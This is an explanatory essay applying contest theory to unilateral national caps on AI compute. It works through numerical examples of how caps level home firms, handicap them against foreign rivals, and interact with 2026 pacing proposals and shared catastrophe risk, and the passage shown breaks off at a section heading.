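# Unilateral national compute caps when firms and states both compete over AI

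## What is a national compute cap, and in what sense are there two contests?

A national compute cap is one country's legal limit on the computing power that an AI developer may use to train models or to do research that makes models more capable. A government might adopt one to slow frontier research, the most advanced AI research, and gain time for work on safety. The cap is unilateral if no other country has agreed to do the same. Companies under a unilateral cap compete with one another and with foreign companies that the cap does not cover. Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend resources to win a prize, can model both rivalries together.

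### What compute is and why a government can limit it

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses to train and run AI models. The word can also mean the number of operations those chips perform. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a developer's compute among three uses. Serving customers (inference) brings in revenue, capability research trains stronger models, and safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. All three draw on the same chips, so chip time spent on one is unavailable for the others.

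A government would struggle to ration the inputs to AI research other than compute. Employees take ideas with them when they leave a laboratory, and anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it. Advanced chips, however, are physical goods that few companies can make, and a large data centre draws enough electricity to be hard to hide. The United States has relied on these properties since October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants to block China's remote access to data centres. A domestic cap would similarly limit the compute available to home firms.

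Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are used for. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an accounting system to track their use. A company would log every job on its chips in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), converting different chips into a common unit. It would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no precise definition of capability research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the web edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, add that the basic method would not hold up against companies with a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that further safeguards could hold the error to about 6 per cent, but nobody has yet run such a system. Some system of this kind still looks unavoidable because, as Lifland (2026)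 points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company could evade almost any restriction on research by moving the forbidden work to unmonitored chips.

### Ceilings, shares and thresholds

Three different rules go by similar names, and only two of them are caps.

A ceiling on a training run limits how many operations a developer may use to train one model. For scale, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, performs 10^25 operations in just under three days. Such a ceiling is simple to state, but a developer can still run any number of smaller experiments, and better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

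A limit on the research share applies to a company's whole stock of chips. Larsen and Dean suggest that capability research should take no more than 15 per cent of a company's compute. In their illustrative accounts, an unrestricted company uses 64 per cent of its compute for this research and 19 per cent for serving customers. Under this rule, the company keeps all its chips and can earn money with the ones it takes off research. The rule also allows more research compute as the company grows. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a developer that cut its research share from 64 to 15 per cent would regain its original amount of research compute in a little over a year, though an uncapped rival of the same size would by then have more than four times as much.

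A reporting threshold does not limit how much compute a developer may use to train a model. The standard example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also set a reporting threshold, at 10^26 operations, but its entry in the AGORA database, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, now lists the order as defunct.

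Even a true cap matters only when it binds, that is, when it is below what the firm would otherwise choose. A 15 per cent limit has a large effect on a company that would otherwise be at 64 per cent, but no effect on one that would be at 10 per cent.

### The private prize and the national prize

Frontier AI firms compete for a private prize, mainly the profits of commercial leadership. States compete for a national prize, the additional benefits a state gains when one of its own firms wins, such as military advantage, tax revenue, and a say over who may use the technology. Since private companies build most frontier models, a state's chance of winning the national prize depends on what its companies do. This creates a two-level contest, in which firms compete with each other within a larger contest among states.

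Both prizes appear in the American debate. According to Gan, the industry's standard objection to restraint is that a lab that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival, which is a worry about the private prize. Amodei (2026) worries about the national prize in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

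In contest theory, a contestant's effort is the costly input it commits, which here is mainly compute. The type of contest determines how effort affects who wins, and economists rely on two simple types.

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays for their effort and the highest effort wins for certain. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth $36 billion. If one spends $10 billion and the other $11 billion, the second wins and makes a profit of $25 billion, while the first loses its $10 billion. The first would have done better to spend $12 billion, but then the second would do better to spend $13 billion, and so on until neither can profit and one prefers to drop out. The other could then win with almost nothing, so the bidding would start again. No pair of fixed bids is therefore stable. In equilibrium, each firm picks an amount at random between zero and $36 billion. Each spends $18 billion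 on average, so their combined spending averages the full value of the prize.

In a lottery contest, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. With the same bids of $10 billion and $11 billion, the second firm has an 11/21 chance of winning, or about 52 per cent. An extra billion only slightly improves a firm's chance, so the firms hold back. In equilibrium, each spends $9 billion, wins half the time and makes an average profit of $9 billion. Their combined spending uses up half the value of the prize.

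Neither type describes AI competition exactly. The auction fits better if the first company to automate its own research would pull away from all the others, because a small lead would then decide the contest, while the lottery fits better if luck in research matters a lot. Gan's model is closer to the lottery because a lab's chance of winning the prize rises smoothly as it arrives earlier.

### Why a state does not simply want what its firms want

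Now the lottery contest has three firms, two home and one foreign, and the prize is still $36 billion. In equilibrium each firm spends $8 billion, so total home effort, *X*, is $16 billion and foreign effort, *Y*, is $8 billion. Each firm has a one-third chance of winning, so the home country's chance of having the winner is *X*/(*X* + *Y*), or two thirds.

If one home firm spends another $1 billion, its chance of winning rises from 33.3 to 36 per cent. That is worth $0.96 billion to the firm, so it roughly breaks even. But half of that increase comes from the other home firm's chance. The country's chance rises only from 66.7 to 68 per cent, which is worth $0.48 billion to the two home firms together, less than the $1 billion spent. Rivalry at home thus pushes the firms to spend more than is best for them jointly, and a government that cared only about their combined profits would want them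 to spend less.

The national prize pulls the other way. The same 1.3 points of extra chance also bring the state closer to a prize that appears in no company's accounts. In this example, a national prize above $39 billion is enough to make the extra billion worthwhile for the country as a whole, and a smaller one is not. So the arithmetic alone does not settle whether a state should want its firms to run faster or slower. It depends on how large the national prize is compared with the private one, and governments have no agreed way of measuring it. (The example also holds foreign effort fixed, which a real rival need not do.)

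Firms also neglect the danger they impose on one another. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys every lab's stake. A lab that speeds up keeps the full improvement in its odds of winning but bears only its own share of the risk it adds. Gan estimates the effect for three labs passing through a "takeoff period", from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through in 18 months, whereas a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months. Gan attributes 65 per cent of the resulting gap in catastrophe risk to the contest for the prize and the rest to the labs' neglect of shared danger, averaging over the two orders in which these causes can be removed.

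Those figures illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast an outcome. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by other researchers. He then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to put half their compute into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs are racing at that speed for self-interested reasons. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent.

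Even the best rule for the labs as a group would not be the best rule for the public, because, as Gan notes, the labs' joint payoff leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses of everyone else. A state should count these, at least for its own population. It has less reason to count harm to foreigners, so even a well-run government may tolerate more danger than would be best for the world.

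### Where policy stood in late 2026

The American debate over the speed of AI research took shape in July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "pace" automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI, but the letter did not say how to do this.

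The most detailed domestic answer followed about a week later in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from a group that forecasts AI development. It sets out four options:

- A temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to devote all their compute to outside customers.
- Minimum allocations: for example, 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety work. That leaves 5 per cent for capability research.
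- An age limit on the AI models that companies may use in AI research. The group's best guess is that a model should have finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors making the estimates.

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option and work towards the harder ones, choosing either the allocations or the age limit. Of the four options, the allocations come closest to a lasting compute cap, and their publication requirement makes good use of the competition between companies. An auditor would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, but hardly needs to if companies must publish whatever they do with the safety compute. A company that slipped capability work into it would be using its own compute to produce results that every competitor could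 use. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, so the group would begin with a minimum of about 5 per cent. It favours acting even before China agrees, because it thinks the United States could speed up again if its lead came under threat.

Larsen and Dean's limit of 15 per cent, published in November, is a milder version of the same idea. They roughly estimate that it would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year if it began in January 2027. Other proposals would slow research without limiting compute. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Institute for Progress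 (IFP), a think tank, made 23 recommendations to prepare the government for pacing, from chip export controls to ways of verifying what data centres do, but none of them is a compute cap.

The White House took a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that commits the companies to four layers of safety checks, including outside reviews and supervision by an independent board, and mentions future laws only vaguely. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reports that it creates no legally binding rules. Gan observes that it contains neither penalties nor any limit on speed. Audits may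 make each lab more careful, but in Gan's model they do not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before.

Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start". In an essay of 30 November he outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to moderate the industry's overall pace. Under the testing provisions, the government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. The speed limit would make a company wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

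A compute cap limits how many chips AI research can use, while a waiting period limits which models can do the research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and wants a longer one. Lifland also has more confidence in compute caps than Amodei does. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similarly good or slightly better than waiting periods, and would ideally use both.

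None of these limits had become law by early December 2026, so the United States had no compute cap. The AI Futures Project names no other country that has one, though it does not survey foreign law. Drafting had barely begun. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing would mean in practice. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

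## How can one cap level the home firms and handicap them abroad?

A firm that can outspend all its rivals has an advantage even when it holds back, because they can never be sure of beating it. A compute cap removes that ability from every firm it binds. If it binds two home firms equally, neither can outspend the other, so the weaker one gains. But if a foreign rival can still exceed the cap, that rival gains instead and may become the favourite even if it values winning less. An all-pay auction between two unequal firms gives exact numbers for both effects.

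### Two unequal firms without a cap

The two firms, a leader and a follower, compete for a prize worth 2 to the leader and 1 to the follower, perhaps because the leader has more customers who would pay for a better model. Effort is spending measured in the same units, so an effort of 0.45 costs 45 per cent of the prize's value to the follower. Each firm chooses its effort without seeing the other's. Both pay, and the firm with the higher effort wins.

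The follower never spends more than 1, because it would then lose money even if it won. The leader could therefore guarantee a win by spending slightly more than 1, for a profit of about 1. But as in an auction between equal firms, no pair of fixed efforts is stable, so both firms randomise.

In equilibrium, each firm chooses its effort at random in a way that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its own effort. An extra 0.1 of effort costs the follower 0.1, so the follower breaks even if that effort adds 10 percentage points to its chance of winning a prize worth 1. For this to hold at every level of effort between 0 and 1, the leader must be equally likely to choose any level in that range. Winning is worth twice as much to the leader, so it breaks even if an extra 0.1 of effort adds only 5 points to its chance. The follower therefore chooses from the same range only half of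 the time and makes no effort the other half.

The leader spends 0.50 on average. The follower spends an average of 0.50 when it competes, but it competes only half of the time, so it spends 0.25 on average overall. The leader wins whenever the follower stays out and half of the time when it competes, so it wins 75 per cent of the time. Its expected profit is 2 × 0.75 − 0.50 = 1, no more than it could get by spending enough to be sure of beating the follower. The follower's expected profit is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

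### The same cap on both firms

Now suppose both firms are home firms and their government limits each to the same maximum effort. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, solved this contest for two lobbyists under a spending limit, with ties settled by a coin toss. They noted that the results also apply to research and development.

A cap between 0.5 and 1 changes neither average spending nor either firm's odds of winning. With a cap of 0.8, both firms behave as before at efforts up to 0.6, and efforts that would have fallen between 0.6 and 1 move to the cap. Those efforts already averaged 0.8, so average spending stays the same. When both firms are in that top range, each wins half the time with or without the cap.

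A cap of 0.45 has a much larger effect. A firm that spends the full 0.45 can do no worse than tie. For the follower, an even chance of a prize worth 1 is worth 0.5, which is more than 0.45, so it always spends the full amount. The leader has to match the follower and can't outspend it. Total spending rises from 0.75 to 0.90, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 75 to 50 per cent. The leader's expected profit drops from 1 to 0.55, while the follower's rises from 0 to 0.05.

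Total spending rises because the leader cuts its average effort by only 0.05 while the follower adds 0.20. Without the cap, the follower stayed out half the time because the leader could always outspend it. The cap removes that threat, so the follower competes every time, which is the levelling effect. Che and Gale conclude that limits on each firm's research spending could increase total spending and shorten the expected time to innovation, the opposite of what a government would want from a cap meant to slow research.

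However, only caps between 0.375 and 0.5 increase total spending. With a cap of 0.2, the firms together spend 0.40, below the original 0.75. The range also narrows as the firms become more alike. If the prize were worth 1.1 to the leader, only caps between about 0.48 and 0.5 would increase total spending, and if the firms were identical, no common cap would do so.

Without a cap, only the two firms that value the prize most compete. Che and Gale show that a low cap can draw in others. Suppose a third home firm values the prize at 0.9. It stays out under a cap of 0.45, because a one-in-three chance of winning is worth only 0.30 to it, less than the 0.45 it would have to spend. Under a cap of 0.29 it joins in, and the three firms together spend 0.87.

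Later work suggests that a government should not expect the increase as a rule:

- Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002), in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, studied contestants who don't know how much the prize is worth to the others. If each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last, or less, a cap does not raise average effort. If each extra unit costs more than the last and there are many contestants, it can.
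- Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a lower cap may raise spending in a particular case but always lowers the amount expected in advance.
- *Bid caps in large contests* covers contests with many different contestants and many prizes, where rigid caps always reduce total costs.

The last result is less reassuring for frontier AI, which has only a handful of serious contestants. With so few, one firm's ability to outspend another can still determine which firms compete at all.

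The levelling effect has some experimental support. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2016), in *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants*, ran all-pay auctions between stronger and weaker players. Weaker players tend to give up in such contests, but caps and tie-breaking rules that strengthened them reduced this discouragement significantly.

### When a firm can pay to exceed the cap

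So far the cap has been absolute. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, point out that many real caps are not. American baseball and basketball teams may exceed their salary caps if they pay a luxury tax. After the 1999 Israeli election, the winner's party was fined $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance laws, but its candidate still took office.

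Kaplan and Wettstein assume that exceeding the cap costs both firms the same extra amount. The firm that spends more therefore still makes the greater effort and wins, so both firms choose their spending as they did without a cap. The leader still spends 0.50 on average and the follower 0.25, and the leader still wins 75 per cent of the time. Only their effort falls, because some of the money now goes on penalties or on less efficient ways of competing.

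Suppose each unit of compute above 0.45 carries a fine of 1 on top of its price. The leader's compute falls from 0.50 to about 0.42 on average, and the follower's from 0.25 to about 0.21. The firms pay the remaining 0.11 in fines. A government that wants slower research but doesn't mind who wins would prefer this to an absolute cap of 0.45, under which the firms use 0.90 in total.

Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent limit resembles this flexible kind of cap, because a company can still raise its research compute by buying more chips. The limit makes research more expensive for every company, but one with twice as many chips may still do twice as much research. A percentage limit would therefore do little to level the home firms.

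Che and Gale (2006), in a reply under the same title, accept the result but show that their own does not require an absolute cap. It depends on whether the cap narrows the gap between the firms. They call a change in costs an "equalizing shift" if it makes it more expensive for the stronger firm to match the weaker firm's outlay. Such a shift makes the contest closer and raises the firms' combined costs.

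Whether that happens can depend on the form of the penalty. Suppose both firms value the prize at 1, but the leader can raise money at half the follower's cost. Without a cap, the efforts and odds are the same as in the original example. A fine does not change the odds, because the leader also raises the money for the fine at half the cost. A penalty that hurts both firms equally, such as prison for executives, reduces the leader's edge. If each unit of effort above 0.45 brings a penalty worth 1, the leader's chance falls from 75 to 65 per cent, and combined costs rise from 0.50 to 0.64.

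The combined costs include the penalties. The two firms' compute use falls slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72. So higher combined costs in Che and Gale's reply mean a closer contest, but not necessarily faster research.

A cap can also narrow the gap between the firms if the stronger one relies more on the capped input. The cap then hurts that firm more, even when both can switch to other inputs. AI developers could partly replace compute with better algorithms, a possibility the worked example leaves out.

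### A cap on the leader alone

Now suppose the leader is a home firm and the follower is foreign. The home government caps the leader at some level *c* below 1, while the follower can spend what it likes. The numbers below illustrate a mechanism and do not describe real firms.

The rival can now win for certain by spending slightly more than *c*, for a profit of 1 − *c*. It will not accept less from spending a smaller amount *b*, so its chance of winning with *b* must be 1 − *c* + *b*. The leader must therefore spend nothing with probability 1 − *c* and otherwise choose its effort uniformly at random between 0 and *c*.

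The leader can no longer expect a profit. It breaks even at an effort of *b* only if its chance of winning is *b*/2, because the prize is worth 2 to it. The rival's effort must therefore lie below *b* with probability *b*/2. That accounts for only *c*/2 of the rival's choices by the time *b* reaches the cap, so with the remaining probability, 1 − *c*/2, the rival spends just above *c*. Three results follow:

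- The leader competes with probability *c* and then spends *c*/2 on average, so its expected spending is *c*²/2.
- The rival spends *c*/2 on average when it stays below the cap and about *c* otherwise. Its expected spending is (*c*/2)(*c*/2) + (1 − *c*/2)*c*, or *c* − *c*²/4.
- The leader can win only when it competes and the rival stays below the cap, and then it wins half of the time. Its chance is *c* × *c*/2 × 1/2, or *c*²/4.

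The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Rule | Leader's average effort | Follower's average effort | Total | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Both capped at 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Both capped at 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Only the leader capped at 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 20% |
| Only the leader capped at 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 5% |

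A cap of 0.9 on both firms does not change the averages, but the same cap on the leader alone cuts its chance of winning from 75 to 20 per cent. The leader's average effort falls only from 0.50 to 0.41. Most of that drop in its chance comes from the rival, which raises its effort from 0.25 to 0.70 because it can now make sure of winning.

A tighter cap further reduces the leader's chance of winning, but the rival also needs less effort to win, so its effort falls. The rival's effort stays above the original 0.25 unless the cap is below about 0.27. Total effort exceeds the original 0.75 when the cap is above about 0.65, so in this contest a mild one-sided cap both weakens the home firm and speeds up the race.

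Published results for unequal limits lead to the same formulas. *The tripartite auction folk theorem* (Levine, Mattozzi and Modica, 2024) solves the two-player all-pay auction with a separate cap for each player. The player who is able and willing to bid more earns the value of the prize minus the cost of matching the other's limit, and the other player earns nothing. With these valuations, the rival's profit is 1 − *c* and the capped leader's is zero.

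Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, derives the formulas in a different way. Both players face the same cap, but the weaker one wins every tie, which has the same effect as being able to bid slightly more. If ties must either go to the same player every time or be decided by a fair coin, an organiser gets the most total effort from the two players by favouring the weaker one and setting the cap at the most that player would ever bid.

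In this example, that cap is 1, and it raises total effort from 0.75 to 1.25. Hart (2016) studied unequal caps directly in *Allocation Games with Caps* and found that they can increase total effort significantly. According to Szech, Hart's best pair of unequal caps leads to essentially the same behaviour. A government trying to slow AI worldwide wants less total effort, so it should avoid capping its leading firm just below the most a foreign rival would spend.

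### How far each contestant can go

Siegel's (2009) *All-Pay Contests* offers a more general theory of why such a small change in the rules can reverse the odds. It gives a formula for expected profits when contestants differ in their costs, valuations and starting positions. The formula relies on each contestant's "reach", the highest score the contestant could choose without making a loss if it were sure to win. In a typical contest for one prize, only the contestant with the highest reach expects a profit, which is what it would gain by winning with a score equal to the second-highest reach.

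Without a cap, the leader's reach is 2 and the rival's is 1, so the leader earns 1. A cap at *c* shortens the leader's reach to *c*. If *c* is 1.5, nothing changes, because the leader can still outspend the rival. If *c* is 0.99, the rival has the longer reach, and the leader's chance of winning falls to about 25 per cent, even though the leader spent more than 0.99 only 1 per cent of the time before the cap. The leader's advantage came from being able to spend more than 1, though it never did so.

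Siegel's formula assumes that costs rise without jumps, so it can only approximate an absolute cap by treating costs as rising very steeply above *c*. *All-Pay Contests with Constraints*, an unfinished draft by Pastine and Pastine (2011), extends the theorem to contests where each contestant has its own absolute limit. The contestant with the second-longest reach earns nothing, even if its own limit is what holds it back. A small change in any other contestant's limit doesn't affect anyone's expected profit.

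The rival may have a limit too. Suppose a chip shortage keeps it from spending more than 0.6. A leader capped at 0.9 can still outspend it and wins about 91 per cent of the time. If the home government lowers the cap to 0.59, the leader's chance of winning falls to about 9 per cent. The advantage switches to the rival once the cap drops below the rival's own limit, so a government needs to know roughly where that limit is to set a safe cap.

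A similar calculation shows that levelling at home depends on where the firms start. *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2009) defines a head start as a fixed bonus added to a contestant's score. An AI developer might have one from models it has already trained. Suppose that both home firms face a cap of 0.45, but the leader starts 0.1 ahead. The leader can match the follower's best effort by spending 0.35, so it can outbid the follower whatever the follower spends. Its chance of winning is about 95 per cent, compared with 75 per cent without a cap and 50 per cent with the cap but a level start. The follower would have a similar advantage if it had the head start instead.

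Pastine and Pastine (2012), in *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits*, found this pattern in a model of elections. If voters initially lean even slightly towards the incumbent, a common spending limit increases the incumbent's chance of winning unless the challenger gets more votes for the same money. A challenger who spends more effectively may benefit from a moderate limit, but a stricter one favours the incumbent again. Identical caps therefore don't guarantee a level contest. A government hoping to help smaller home labs would need to know whether they were short of money or already behind.

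### Two home firms and a foreign rival

When a cap covers several home firms, its levelling effect at home and its handicap abroad can interfere with each other. In the earlier example, two home firms value the prize at 2 and 1, with no head start. Suppose there is also a foreign firm that values it at 0.8. Without a cap, the foreign firm stays out because both home firms value the prize more, so a home firm is certain to win.

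Now the home government caps both of its firms at 0.45. The foreign firm can guarantee a win by spending slightly more than that, for a profit of about 0.35. In equilibrium, the weaker home firm drops out, the home leader wins about 6 per cent of the time, and the foreign firm wins the other 94 per cent. The cap no longer encourages the weaker home firm to compete, because matching the leader at 0.45 was worthwhile only while nobody could spend more.

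If the foreign firm values the prize at only 0.4, it stays out, because beating the home firms would cost it more than the prize is worth. Each home firm then spends 0.45 and wins half of the time, as it would if there were no foreign firm. In this model, a cap can therefore level the home firms without letting a foreign firm win the prize, provided the cap is higher than the most that any foreign firm could or would spend.

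A cap can also have both effects when home firms compete for something that foreign firms cannot win, such as their own government's contracts. It may make competition for those contracts more equal while weakening the same firms abroad. The figures above would not apply directly, because a firm's investment in compute would serve both contests.

### What makes the reversal so sudden

The reversal depends on the assumption that the highest effort always wins. If the leader spends 0.900, a rival that spends 0.901 gets the entire prize. Being able to exceed the cap slightly is therefore worth as much as being able to exceed it by a lot, and the leader's chance of winning changes abruptly as soon as the cap drops below the rival's reach.

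If luck also affects who wins, the extra 0.001 improves the chance of winning only slightly. In a lottery contest with the same two valuations, holding the leader to 90 per cent of its usual effort lowers its chance by only about 3 percentage points. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that the increase in total spending that Che and Gale found under a common cap does not occur in a lottery contest. *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests* similarly finds that, in contests with several players where the highest bid may lose, total effort is greatest with no cap.

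The 20 and 5 per cent chances therefore apply to a race in which the smallest edge in compute decides the winner. AI research might come closest to such a race just before the first company automates it. A one-sided cap would be most dangerous then, because a small difference in compute could determine which leading firm automated research first.

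## Do foreign firms speed up or slow down when one country caps its own?

A cap on home firms can raise or lower a foreign firm's effort. If the foreign firm is behind, the cap improves its chance of winning and makes extra effort more worthwhile. If it is ahead, it can ease off and still expect to win. Both reactions appeared in the all-pay auction, where effort changed abruptly once the cap dropped below the rival's reach. In a lottery contest, effort changes gradually, and a short formula describes the change.

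### The best response in a lottery contest

Suppose three home firms and one foreign firm compete for a prize worth 1 to each. Without a cap, each firm spends 0.1875 and wins a quarter of the time. Total home effort *X* is therefore 0.5625 and foreign effort *Y* is 0.1875. The home country has a 75 per cent chance of having the winner.

The foreign firm wins with probability *Y*/(*X* + *Y*), so its expected profit is *Y*/(*X* + *Y*) − *Y*. Extra effort raises its chance at a rate of *X*/(*X* + *Y*)² and costs 1 per unit. The firm does best where the gain and the cost are equal, which means (*X* + *Y*)² = *X*. Its best response is therefore:

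*Y* = √*X* − *X*

As *X* falls from 0.5625, *Y* rises until both equal 1/4, then falls if *X* falls further. *Y* would still peak when the two are equal if the foreign firm valued the prize at more or less than 1.

When the foreign firm responds according to this formula, the home country's chance of winning, *p*, equals √*X*, and foreign effort equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Effort falls on either side of that point. A firm that is far behind gains little from another unit of effort because its rivals are spending so much more, while a firm that is almost certain to win has little left to gain.

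The table shows what happens when a cap holds every home firm to the same effort. The numbers are again only illustrative. The last column gives the offset, the part of the home reduction that extra foreign effort cancels.

| Cap per home firm | Home effort, *X* | Foreign effort, *Y* | Home chance of winning | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 75% | – |
| 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.248 | 55% | 23% |
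| 1/12 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.237 | 39% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.185 | 24% | about −1% |

With a cap of 0.10, home firms cut their effort by 0.2625 and the foreign firm adds about 0.060, which offsets about 23 per cent of the cut. The offset is larger under milder caps, up to a third for a cap that barely binds. The foreign firm never makes up the whole cut, so total effort falls in every row.

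Capping a leading country therefore increases foreign effort until the two sides are level. If the cap tightens beyond that point, the foreign firm starts to ease off, but it returns to its original effort only when the cap limits each home firm to a ninth of its earlier effort. By then the home country's chance of winning has dropped from 75 to 25 per cent. But if a country already trails a single foreign firm, any further cut at home also reduces foreign effort.

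Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found a similar asymmetry when contestants can commit to an effort before their rivals choose. With two unequal players, a favourite who commits first chooses more effort than it otherwise would, which discourages the underdog, while an underdog who commits first chooses less, which lets the favourite relax. A leading country that caps its own compute also makes a commitment, but to less effort, whereas Dixit's favourite would commit to more.

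Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, shows that the pattern holds beyond the exact lottery formula, in a broad family of two-player contests where luck affects performance. In all of them, a player works hardest when its chance of winning is one half. However, the result requires that either player could match the other's performance by making the same effort, even if that effort costs one of them more. If the players work in different ways, for example because one takes bigger risks in research, the favourite may not ease off when its rival does. This might apply to a foreign AI lab that relies more on unusual algorithms than on compute.

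### Several foreign firms, scarce chips and subsidies

The slowdown past parity also depends on having only one foreign firm. Two foreign firms would still have to race each other, even if the home firms did very little.

With a second foreign firm in the example, each of the five firms spends 0.16 without a cap, and the home country wins 60 per cent of the time. A cap of 0.10 on each home firm raises combined foreign effort from 0.32 to 0.41, which cancels about half of the home reduction. A tighter cap raises foreign effort further, to as much as 0.50 if the home firms drop out entirely. This fits Dixit's result for contests with many players, in which any player would commit to extra effort as long as no rival has a better than even chance of winning. A government that faces several evenly matched foreign labs should therefore not expect a tighter cap to reduce their effort.

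In these examples, foreign firms can buy all the compute they want. Suppose instead that there is one foreign firm and a chip shortage keeps it from spending more than 0.20. With a home cap of 0.10, the foreign firm can add only 0.0125, so the offset is about 5 per cent and the home country still wins 60 per cent of the time.

A foreign government that saw the cap as an opportunity could make the response larger by raising the value of winning through subsidies or promised contracts. If it raised that value from 1 to 1.5, foreign effort would reach 0.37, the offset would be about 70 per cent, and the home country's chance of winning would fall to 45 per cent. Total effort would rise only if the foreign prize almost doubled.

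The size of the response depends heavily on what the basic formula leaves out. Foreign labs that are short of chips may want to speed up but be unable to. If they have spare chips and a government eager to take the lead, the 23 per cent offset is too low.

### When the contestants share a danger

A lottery contest also leaves out the danger that a government would be trying to reduce. Gan includes it in his model of three AI labs, which lose everything if any one of them causes a catastrophe. The labs start level. Each chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research and keeps to that share throughout the takeoff period. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. Gan's other main assumptions are:

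- Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress at a given level of capability. Better models also make research ten times as fast by the end of the period.
- A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds.
- Half of the danger comes from having powerful models in use, and half from training stronger ones. In a full-speed race, three quarters of it falls in the last three months.
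- A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals therefore wins the commercial prize 55 per cent of the time.
- The prize is worth three times as much as the rest of a lab's value, and labs discount the future by 3 per cent a year.

Gan assumed most of these inputs or fitted them to his starting scenario, in which racing labs put 50 per cent of their compute into capability research and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under the common rule that is best for the labs as a group, each lab puts in 0.06 per cent of its compute, and the risk of catastrophe is 6 per cent. If Gan instead assumes a 25 per cent risk at full speed, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent.

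Gan then holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two respond:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab almost stops its research, its rivals also cut the share of compute they spend on research, from 50 to 35 per cent. A trailing firm in the lottery contest does the opposite. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, but most of that fall comes from the restrained lab's own caution. If the rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, Gan's formula would put the risk at about 61 per cent, so their response accounts for only about four points. Research has diminishing returns in the model, so a 15-point cut delays a rival by only about two months.

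### Why rivals might speed up instead

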